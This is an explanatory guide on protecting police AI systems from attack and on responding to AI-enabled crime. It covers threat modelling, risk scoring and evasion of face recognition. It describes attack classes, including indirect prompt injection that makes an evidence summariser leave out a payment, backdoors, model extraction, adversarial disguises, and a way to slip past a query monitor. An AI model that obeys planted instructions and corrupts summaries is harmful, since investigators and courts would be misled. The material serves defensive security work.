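# Protecting police AI from attack and responding to criminal use of AI

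## Police AI and the two kinds of threat to it

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, read number plates, sort the contents of seized phones and summarise evidence. Criminals can interfere with these systems. A wanted person may disguise their face so that a camera misses it, or someone may tamper with the data a supplier uses to build a tool. Criminals also use AI themselves, for instance to clone a relative's voice for a fraud. A force has to protect its own AI and deal with AI-enabled crime, meaning offences committed with the help of AI. The two jobs overlap because evidence faked with AI ends up in the police's own software.

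### What police use AI for

The UK government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) lists the uses the government considers most promising. Many concern evidence. Software can search and sort the data on seized devices, black out private details in documents and video, summarise case files, help officers work out what they must disclose to the defence, and look for deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that pass for real). Other tools identify people and vehicles. In control rooms, AI can transcribe and sort calls to 101, the non-emergency number, but the government does not currently support using it to answer 999 calls. The rest is mostly office work, such as translating documents, transcribing witness statements and filling in forms.

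Chief officers have paid for most of this out of their own budgets. The government added more than £50 million in grants over two financial years and has since announced another £141 million, of which £26 million is for a national face recognition system. Some of the rest will buy 40 new live face recognition units, which compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Another part will fund a National Centre for AI in Policing (PoliceAI), which began to form in April 2026. Its first-year priorities include AI assistants for case files and disclosure, and faster analysis of CCTV.

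INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes an operation that the international police organisation coordinated in Tunis in June 2026. Over five days, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries extracted 108,076 facial images from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) and AI-written scripts automated part of the work, and the system removed duplicates and poor-quality pictures. That left 6,362 images, about 6%, ready for INTERPOL's face recognition system. Iraqi officers contributed hundreds more from their own intelligence files. Trained staff reviewed the AI output, and the operation identified 126 suspects.

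Most of the 108,076 face images were never compared with the database. Anyone protecting such a system has to examine the filtering as well as the matching, because a person whose every picture fails the quality check is left out of the search.

### How a model works, and how it errs

Most of these tools depend on machine learning. A developer gathers a large set of examples, often each with the right answer attached (a label), instead of writing rules for telling one face from another. A model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The developer then tests the model on examples not used in training, and the user applies it to new material.

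*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage. The division matters for security because an attacker needs access to the data, the code or the model's parameters to corrupt the training stage, but may only need to stand in front of the camera at the deployment stage.

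In a face search, the model turns each picture into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition* describes a system in which an algorithm encodes the new picture (the probe), compares it with the templates on file and returns a list of the most similar faces. INTERPOL's officers then examine the pictures by eye and record the result as potential candidate, no candidate or inconclusive. Ageing, cosmetics, plastic surgery, the effects of drug use and the angle of the head affect the comparison, and INTERPOL warns that a poor picture may make the search less accurate or impossible. A person trying to avoid recognition exploits the same difficulties that arise when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

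Live face recognition cannot give an officer a list of lookalikes for every passer-by, so it needs a match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Setting the threshold involves a compromise between false positives and false negatives. A false positive is an incorrect alert, such as when the system mistakes a stranger for someone on the watchlist. A false negative is a missing alert when someone on the watchlist walks past.

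Write *s* for the similarity score and *t* for the threshold. The two error rates are then

- false positive rate = the probability that *s* > *t* when the two pictures show different people;
- false negative rate = the probability that *s* ≤ *t* when they show the same person.

As *t* rises, the first probability falls or stays the same, and the second rises or stays the same. In practice, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap. For example, a photograph of the suspect's sister can score higher than a bad photograph of the suspect. If every same-person pair scored higher than every different-person pair, a force could set the threshold between the two groups and make no errors.

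In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, the system flags 9 of those 10 and 50 of the other 9,990. Only 9 of its 59 alerts, about 15%, are correct, even though it wrongly flags just one in 200 of the people who aren't on the watchlist. Raising the threshold to 0.70 cuts the false alerts to 5, but the system then finds only 7 of the wanted people. Changing the threshold can't both reduce false alerts and find more wanted people. A better model or sharper pictures might do both, because they widen the gap between the scores of wanted people and those of everyone else.

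A wanted person tries to bring their match score below the system's threshold, while an impostor at an identity check tries to get above it. If a force raises the threshold after a run of mistaken stops, it also makes it easier for a wanted person to avoid a match. Anyone testing the system should therefore use the same threshold as officers do.

### AI as target and AI as tool

When AI is the target, the offender wants a police system to fail, leak information or mislead its users. The system may be working exactly as its developer built it, but the attacker has found an input, or a way into the training data, that makes it produce the wrong result. Ordinary computer intrusion also threatens police AI, so a force has to guard against both. Someone who steals an administrator's password can copy a face database without knowing anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues deal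 only with attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave ordinary intrusions to conventional cybersecurity.

When criminals use AI as a tool, the victim is usually outside the police. For example, a fraudster clones a voice, or an extortionist fabricates a compromising picture. The force's systems may be unaffected, but officers can find it difficult to recognise what has happened, trace who did it and prove it in court.

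Fabricated evidence can be both kinds of threat. Suppose someone in a dispute uses a video generator to make a clip of an assault that never took place, and gives it to the police. Making the clip is a use of AI as a tool. If the person has also altered the clip so that the force's deepfake detector passes it as genuine, it is an attack on police AI too. A program that summarises case files may then include the false assault in the summary that an investigator reads first. The UK government has given PoliceAI a "Policing AI Threat Hub" whose work includes protecting the justice system from AI-generated false evidence and finding reliable deepfake detectors for forces.

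Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A detector that often flags genuine recordings as fake would help them do this, so a police force cannot deal with fake evidence simply by making its detector more sensitive.

### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by several features, including the kind of system and the attacker's goal. The system may be predictive AI, which classifies or scores things (a face matcher or a number-plate reader, for example), or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An attack on availability stops people from using the system, an attack on integrity makes it give wrong answers, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model or the data behind it. For generative systems they add misuse, where someone gets round the owner's restrictions on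 the system.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Many attacks fall between the two. White-box tests are useful mainly for showing the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do, and recent methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Few criminals can send queries to a police face search, but an attacker without access can train a substitute model and craft an attack against that, because attacks on one model often work on another. Keeping a system off the public internet therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

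The table gives the main classes. The definitions follow the NIST taxonomy, and the police examples are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Attack class | Stage | What the attacker does | Police example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Changes what a working model sees or reads so that it gives a wrong answer | A wanted person wears a disguise that keeps their similarity score below the match threshold |
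| Data poisoning | Training | Inserts or alters examples in the training data | A contractor mislabels pictures of one type of weapon, and the finished image classifier overlooks it |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Plants a hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | A number-plate reader works normally except on vehicles that carry a particular mark |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Collects answers to many queries and builds a copy | A customer of the firm that supplies a force's face matcher copies it and rehearses disguises in private |
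| Membership inference | Deployment | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | An outsider learns that a person's photograph was in a set of victims' images |
| Model inversion | Deployment | Uses the model to reconstruct features of its training data | Someone recovers a likeness from a model that a developer trained on custody photographs |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Types instructions that override those of the system's owner | A member of the public gets a force's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions |
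| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Hides instructions in material that a language model will read | A suspect plants text in a file, and the force's summariser leaves out a payment |

An evasion attack uses an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In a backdoor attack, the offender must corrupt the model during training and present the trigger later. Needing both steps makes the attack harder to carry out, but it is also harder to detect because the model behaves normally in tests without the trigger.

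The privacy attacks are more limited than one might expect from their names. Model extraction produces a copy that performs about as well as the original at the same task, though not an exact duplicate, and an attacker can use that copy to rehearse an evasion. Model inversion typically produces images that resemble the training pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Membership inference reveals only whether a person's record is in the dataset, but for some police datasets that fact alone would be damaging.

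Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart. A sentence in a witness's email can therefore act as a command. In a direct injection the system's own user types the command, while in an indirect injection a third party writes it and often harms the user, here the officer who asked for a summary.

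The NIST taxonomy is awkward to use as a checklist in places. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out that model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself instead of its data, has three separate identifiers in the NIST scheme, depending on the attacker's goal and the route in. They sort attacks by technique alone and arrive at eleven types. They also add some that the NIST list lacks, including code injection, in which a model's files contain hostile program code. That omission is serious for a police force that downloads models from the internet. The NIST terms are still the better common vocabulary for dealing with suppliers, because other guides, including the Japanese one, map their own categories onto them.

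No complete defence exists against any of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no mathematical proof of security, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Stronger attacks have repeatedly defeated published defences.

### Two early forecasts

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, named law enforcement as one of five areas most exposed to attacks on AI. Its argument rested more on how police buy technology than on algorithms. Most forces are small, so they would buy finished products from various private companies, and no single force would have the market power to demand strong security. Police data systems were also less secure than military ones, which would make training data easier to steal or corrupt. Comiter expected criminals to attack face recognition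 much as they had once dyed their hair to avoid being recognized, and imagined "smart silencers" that would make one gun sound like another to acoustic detectors.

In February 2019, University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime helped bring together 31 people from universities, business, police and government for two days to rank possible AI crimes. The results appeared in 2020. Small groups rated each crime for the harm it would do, the gain to the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers added harm to gain, added achievability to difficulty of defeat, and used the lower of the two sums as the crime's score. A crime therefore scored low if it was devastating but impossible to commit, or if it was easy but would bring little harm or gain.

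Participants were most concerned about audio and video impersonation. The other five crimes of highest concern were phishing messages tailored to each victim, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news, disrupting AI-controlled systems and using driverless vehicles as weapons. Participants were much less concerned about attacks on the tools police rely on. Tricking face recognition ranked in the middle because they expected it to enable only small crimes. Evading AI that searches for evidence ranked near the bottom because they doubted that anyone could do it, though they thought it would be difficult to stop if someone did.

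Comiter saw police AI as a natural target, while the London participants mostly thought criminals had better uses for their time than attacking it. The evidence so far partly supports both views. People do try to fool face recognition for money. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

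The methods are crude. Researchers showed in 2016 that specially printed spectacle frames could mislead a face recognition model, a result Comiter emphasised, but the fraudsters bought wigs. Attackers used similarly simple methods against a commercial detector of phishing websites. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. A force that tests its systems only against sophisticated published attacks may miss the simpler attacks it is most likely to face.

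None of the real-world cases in the NIST taxonomy involves a police system. This only weakly supports the London ranking, because a successful evasion produces no alert and a police force may never learn of it. Comiter made a similar point about armed forces, whose enemies might save an attack for when it mattered most.

Poisoning has stayed rare, as the London participants expected. The known cases all involved systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. Internet users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day of its release in 2016; spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter; and someone fed altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. A police tool that retrains itself on reports from the public would run the same risk. Using a fixed model and a controlled training set would avoid that particular route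 of attack.

Comiter was right about purchasing, since PoliceAI will develop new models only in exceptional cases and will otherwise test commercial and openly available ones. Individual forces will host and run most of them. Comiter also suggested that a national body might coordinate purchasing and security standards, and the UK is now building something close to that. But PoliceAI will not assess the cybersecurity of models, which remains the job of the Police Digital Service.

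The high ranking for impersonation among criminal uses of AI looks well judged. Deepfakes were already among the methods used against ID.me in 2020, and the UK government now lists false evidence among its concerns. But the ranking had no separate category for AI-made sexual images, which have since led to new criminal law. Since May 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create, adapt or supply a tool that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and the government has brought in similar legislation against tools that generate child sexual abuse material. The gap may be partly due to the weight given to scale. Participants gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm rating because it affects one person at a time. Rating harm this way will understate abuse that is devastating to each victim and, with a cheap enough tool, very common.

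Police preparation has lagged behind the forecasts. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, spent four months consulting government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. It concluded that UK law enforcement is, in the words of Lancaster University's headline, "inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime". The Threat Hub is meant to improve training, guidance and the recording of AI-enabled crime. Until officers record whether AI played a part in an offence, a force cannot tell from its own records how much of its fraud or blackmail involved AI in the ways the London participants predicted.

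## Listing a force's AI systems and ranking the threats to them

A force must know where it uses AI before it can protect those systems, and its leaders may not know. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, apologised to MPs for wrong evidence about a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans from a match in Birmingham. The force's intelligence had mentioned a game against West Ham that never took place. According to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), Guildford said the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. He had previously told MPs that the force did not use AI, and Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the admission came weeks after repeated denials. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reported that an acting chief constable then suspended Copilot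 "until further notice".

Nobody had attacked the force, but leaders who don't know Copilot is in use can't ask which documents it reads or who could plant a misleading sentence in one.

The procedure has five steps. The force lists its systems, marks the inputs that outsiders control, writes a threat model for each system, scores the threats and decides what to test first.

### Listing the systems

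Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)*, dated February 2026, gives staff eleven questions for deciding whether a product uses AI, such as whether it translates language, predicts risks or finds patterns in large volumes of data. If the answer to one or a few of them is yes, the product probably uses AI. The questions are broad, and one asks whether the technology supports "the delivery of information", which would include ordinary email. Listing too many systems is tolerable at this stage, since a force can trim the list later but can't protect a system that isn't on it.

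The two forces require each system to have an inventory entry that describes its approved use and names its owner. A security team will also want to know the supplier and version, what data the system can access, who acts on its output and how to switch it off.

AI features inside bought software are the hardest to find. A supplier can add a summarising feature to a case-management program in a routine update, without anyone in the force ordering it. The force therefore has to ask suppliers about AI features, and ask again with each update. Staff also bring in tools themselves. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre surveyed public bodies for its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that half of respondents gave only some of their staff access to cloud-based language models. It warns that such limits can reflect sensible caution but can also lead staff to use unapproved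 tools, and it tells organisations to cover informal use from the start.

A force can check its own list of AI systems against outside ones. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, has compiled a survey of AI in English and Welsh forces from case studies, public reports and procurement data. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the UK government promised a public registry of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026. Neither is likely to include features added in very recent software updates.

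### Marking what outsiders control

For each system on the list, the force writes down which inputs a suspect or a member of the public can alter. A person walking past a live face recognition camera controls how their face looks, but not the lighting or the watchlist. A suspect controls far more of the input to an evidence summariser, because they wrote the messages and named the files on the phone, and they may have expected the police to seize it one day. The force also records which inputs insiders can alter, because an officer or contractor may be able to edit the watchlist.

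*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides a system into four elements: the environment it runs in (networks, computing and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. Checking its list against these elements can help a police force avoid leaving out the server or the operating system. But the framework defines data as what developers use to train and tune the model. This excludes live inputs, such as the face in front of a camera or the text on a seized phone, so a force should list those in a separate column.

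The list should also record what outsiders can see of each system's output. Proofpoint, an email security company, used to attach its spam model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it large numbers of emails, collected the scores and trained a substitute model on them, which they could then attack as often as they liked. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of feedback as the first thing a real attacker looks for. An attacker could learn much more from an online crime-reporting assistant that replies at once than from walking past a face recognition camera, which reveals only whether an officer stops them. This is why the Surrey and Sussex policy requires limits on what a model returns to queries.

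### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what access they have. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that a threat model should describe the whole system, because a real attacker has a broader aim than fooling a model. For a summariser, the attacker might be a fraud suspect who wants the investigator to miss one payment. The suspect knows that police use a language model but not which one, can write anything on their own phone and never sees the summary. They can't refine their wording on the force's system, so they would have to practise on a public one and hope that the wording also works on the force's.

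MITRE's ATLAS, a free public catalogue of methods for attacking AI, helps a force find attacks it has not thought of. It arranges the methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final damage. A team can take its fraud suspect through the stages and ask how that person would manage each one. ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and demonstrations by researchers and red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission), so an entry doesn't prove that criminals use the method. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and it covers only what adversaries do, so a force needs to assess accidents separately.

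SAFE-AI, which is also public, links threats, many of them from ATLAS, to security controls in the catalogue that US federal agencies use. It adds interview questions for assessors and notes on the risk that remains. Kressel and colleagues cover three of the seven steps in the US government's risk management process (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them) and leave out fairness, explainability and reliability. Leaving out reliability is awkward for police, because an officer reading an AI summary that omits a payment can't tell whether the cause was a hidden instruction, which SAFE-AI covers, or an ordinary error, which it doesn't.

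The Surrey and Sussex policy requires red-team testing, logging and controls on who can change data, but its scope excludes the use of AI against the forces, such as AI-written phishing emails, fake profiles and advanced malware. A force may reasonably cover those attacks in another policy, but they still belong in the threat model, because an attacker who wants to alter a watchlist may find it easiest to trick an administrator into revealing a password.

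### Scoring likelihood and harm

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) gives police a public method for turning such descriptions into a ranking. UNICRI is the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. The questionnaire has 24 pairs of questions. One half of each pair asks how likely a harmful event is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and the other asks how serious it would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). The team multiplies the two:

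risk score = likelihood × harm

A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. "Moderate" harm (3) means significant disruption with fairly straightforward recovery. "Severe" harm (4) means serious harm from which recovery could be difficult, costly or slow.

INTERPOL and UNICRI designed the questionnaire to find harm to individuals and communities, and state that it does not replace a cybersecurity assessment. Only one pair of questions deals directly with attack. It covers weaknesses in the system's robustness, with corrupted data and downtime after a cyber-attack as examples. A force that answered the pair only once would give disguises, poisoned training data and hidden instructions a single combined score. It can avoid this by answering the pair separately for each threat in its threat model.

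The UK's Police Digital Service has written guidance specifically on AI security. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment v1.0* (2025) sets out how to assess security risks at every stage of a system's life. Its *NCSP Artificial Intelligence & LLM (Large Language Models) standard v1.1* (2024), which replaced a 2023 standard, lists required controls and has a section for developers. The public catalogue carries only an abstract of each document, marked "Official", whereas the service's general security principles are marked for public release. Outsiders can therefore learn the purpose of the two documents, but not which controls they require or whether they factor in the attacker's costs. Forces are expected to use them. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* recommends the Police Digital Service template and suggests INTERPOL's scoring.

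The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for the whole public sector, uses the same multiplication and attaches probabilities to the likelihood scores. A score of 1 means less than 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means 50–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The scale has no time period, so a force needs to choose one, such as a year. The toolkit notes that AI projects have little historical data to draw on and recommends combining expert judgement with experiments. Security is only one of its nine risk categories, so it doesn't list attacks. A force can find those in ATLAS or in the government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

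Multiplying scores overstates the risk from rare events compared with common ones. A threat with a likelihood score of 5 is at least sixteen times as probable as one with a score of 1, but its score is only five times as high. The method is good enough for sorting threats into rough groups, but a difference of one or two points means little.

### How realistic are the attacks?

The likelihood score depends on whether criminals use the attacks that succeed in laboratories, and researchers disagree about that. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) calls adversarial examples "a clear and present danger" and expects the risk to grow as AI moves into places where people have a reason to cheat it. Even sceptics find that the attacks work well in the laboratory. Eykholt and colleagues, who are among them, trained an ordinary image classifier that got 93% of small test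 pictures right, but only 2% under a white-box attack. Training it on attacked pictures raised its accuracy under attack to 52%, but lowered its accuracy on normal pictures to 83%.

That attack used gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and the attacker uses it to alter the image step by step towards a wrong answer. Calculating a gradient requires the model itself or a good substitute. Researchers have good reason to assume this much access, because many published defences worked only by making gradients hard to calculate and failed once someone found a way around that.

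The sceptics reply that such tests grant attackers access they rarely have and ignore easier methods. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacking or defending machine learning, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Most attack papers measured the resources an attack needs by the number of queries to the model, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing.

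A proposed attack on hospital software shows how generous assumptions about an attacker's knowledge can be. The software looks for staff who open patient records without good reason, and the attacker is a nurse or doctor trying to hide one improper request. This person is assumed to know everything about the detection model and, in the weaker version of the attack, 30% of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculated that a week's log holds about 82,500 requests, so the attacker must know nearly 25,000 of them, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone with that much access to the hospital's systems could probably bypass the detector altogether.

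Their second objection is that attackers have to practise and can be seen doing so. They added a simple monitor to the image classifier that raised an alarm when successive queries were nearly identical. The white-box attack had succeeded in all 100 trials against the version hardened by training, but with the monitor in place it succeeded in 7 before detection. However, the monitor kept only the last 50 queries, and the attack worked nearly every time once the researchers put enough harmless queries between the hostile ones. Such monitoring also protects a force only if the attacker practises on the force's own system rather than a copy.

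An attacker doesn't need gradients to exploit the underlying weakness either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever work best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, takes the sceptical side but regards blind changes as the most practical attack, since they need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Both sides can therefore accept that models break easily, but they disagree about how a criminal would attack them, and the sceptics have better evidence on that question.

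### What documented incidents show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) later classified cases from the same database, labelling two as white-box adversarial attacks and most of the others as traditional attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues also conducted the phishing detector study that found cropped and blurred images. In July 2022 alone, that detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, the great majority of which were simply unlike anything in its training data.

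Eykholt and colleagues examined four cases from ATLAS. Researchers or a company's own testers carried out three, including the Proofpoint case. Criminals carried out the fourth, in China in 2018. They took high-definition photographs of real people, animated them with a deepfake app and used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the result into a face check. They used the identities they gained to issue fake tax invoices. They could retry the check without limit or penalty, so a cap on failed attempts would have made the attack much harder.

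Another case involves Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to law enforcement agencies. Researchers found that the company had left source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server that anyone could reach. A criminal who found them first could have downloaded information about the model and prepared a white-box attack. The security mistake would have given the criminal full access to the model, which was the unrealistic part of the laboratory scenario.

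Other recorded attacks also relied on ordinary intrusion. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attacking the software around a model is often more practical than attacking its mathematics, provided the attacker can get access. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and it collected user names and files from the machines that installed it. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and others were still turning up a year later. People who run AI systems seem to be aware of these threats. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), they worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks concerns evasion.

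Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. A force should therefore keep gradient-based attacks on its list, but score them lower because of the lack of known cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a force scores three threats to two systems. A wanted person could try to get past live face recognition with a calculated pattern on their clothing or, more simply, with a cap and a lowered head. A suspect could try to mislead the evidence summariser with hidden instructions in a file. All the numbers here are invented.

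The team gives a missed face a harm score of 3, because the force loses a chance to make an arrest but can look for the person again. It gives a corrupted summary a 4, because an investigator may drop a line of inquiry and a court may never hear of it. At first the team defines likelihood as the chance that a single attempt works, which puts the calculated pattern at the top with 15 points.

It then counts the attacker's cost. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, an attack is worth trying when

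*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that it works, *G* is what success is worth to the attacker and *C* is what it costs. If getting past one camera is worth £500 to a wanted person, the pattern returns £450 on average and costs £10,000 in skilled work. The cap returns only £50 but costs £10. Hiding a payment worth £20,000 to the suspect returns £8,000 for about £100 of effort.

The team uses these figures to guess how many people will try each attack in a year. If *n* people try, and their attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team expects one attempt with the pattern in 25 years, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.04 × 0.90, or about 4%. The team then converts each yearly chance into a likelihood score with the UK government's scale.

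| Threat | One attempt works | Harm | First score | Attacker's cost | Attempts a year | At least one works in a year | Score with cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated pattern (face recognition) | 90% | 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 | £10,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Cap and lowered head (face recognition) | 10% | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | £10 | 10 | 65% | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Hidden instructions (summariser) | 40% | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | £100 | 3 | 78% | 4 × 4 = 16 |

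The summariser now ranks above face recognition, and the pattern has dropped from first place to last. The cap is a bigger threat than the pattern, even though it fails nine times in ten, because far more people will try it.

The pattern ranks below the cap unless its yearly chance of success reaches 50%. That could happen quickly if someone began selling a working version for £20. With ten buyers a year, its score would return to 15. The summariser's lead is less certain, because its score falls to 12, level with the cap, if one suspect a year tries hidden instructions instead of three. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because wording that fools a summariser once will probably fool it again until someone fixes the flaw.

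The force should test the summariser first, then check whether caps and lowered heads prevent a face match. Both tests are inexpensive. Staff can plant instructions in dummy files and check what the summary leaves out, and volunteers on a test watchlist can walk past a camera wearing caps or with their heads lowered. The force can then replace its guessed values of *p* with measured ones. Testing a calculated pattern properly takes specialists, so a small force can leave that to the supplier or a national body, and score the threat again when the attack gets cheaper.

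Testing and repairs may not reduce the summariser's risk enough. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise forces to bring every medium, high or extreme risk down to low, which means a score of 3 or less. With harm at 4, even a likelihood of 1 gives a score of 4, so no filter for hidden instructions can meet the target alone. The force also has to reduce the harm, for example by requiring an investigator to read the original messages before closing a line of inquiry.

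## Testing face recognition, number-plate readers and video analysis against evasion

When a volunteer wearing a cap walks past a face recognition camera, testers can learn more from the similarity score than from whether the system raises an alert. If they record the score with and without the cap, they can estimate how well the disguise would work at another alert threshold or with a second camera.

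### From a face to a score

A face recognition model turns a picture into a template, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The list is usually 128 or 512 numbers long, according to Evtimov's doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. Training adjusts the model so that pictures of the same person produce vectors that are close together, while pictures of different people produce vectors that are far apart.

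One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*,

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

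A live system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist and raises an alert if the highest score exceeds the threshold *t*. A longer list therefore gives each passer-by who isn't on it more chances to be falsely matched. Suppose one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match and the list holds 500 faces. The chance of a false alert for each such passer-by is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 200. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts at the same threshold.

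### Why small changes can move the score

Let *x* be the picture of a face and *s*(*x*, *w*) its similarity to an entry *w* on the watchlist. An attacker adds a change *d* to the picture. To keep the change inconspicuous, they limit its size: ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small number. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes two goals:

- dodging, or avoiding a match: choose *d* so that *s*(*x* + *d*, *w*) ≤ *t*, where *w* is the attacker's own entry;
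- impersonation, or matching as someone else: choose *d* so that *s*(*x* + *d*, *v*) > *t*, where *v* is another person's entry.

Dodging is usually easier than impersonation, because the attacker can move away from their own vector in any direction, while an impostor has to get close to one particular vector.

A model's gradient explains why a tiny change can be enough. Write *gᵢ* for the amount by which the score moves when the *i*-th value in the picture changes by one unit. For small changes, the score moves by about the sum of *gᵢ* × *dᵢ*. If the attacker can change each value by at most ε, the largest fall they can cause is roughly

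ε × (|*g₁*| + |*g₂*| + … + |*gₙ*|)

Many face models take a picture of 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 values. If each |*gᵢ*| is 0.001 and the attacker can change each value by 1% of its range, the score could fall by 0.01 × 37,632 × 0.001, or about 0.38. That would lower a clear match at 0.75 to 0.37. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.002. An attacker therefore has to calculate the changes, and ordinary camera noise rarely does as much damage.

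In the standard demonstration of evasion, Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint calculated pattern to a picture that a classifier had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Slides from a University of Washington computing course reproduce the example.

Someone walking down a street can't adjust every pixel in the camera's picture. Sharif's thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, argues that attacks defined only by a maximum size for pixel changes have limited practical meaning for computer security. A physical attack can make a large change, but the change must fit on an object the person can wear or carry and keep working as the light, distance and angle vary.

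### Disguises and calculated patches

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used printed spectacle frames to attack face recognition. The same team's *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018) produced glasses both for dodging recognition and for impersonating someone else. These experiments showed that an attack could still work when the glasses were photographed. They are weak evidence about current systems, because the models have changed since.

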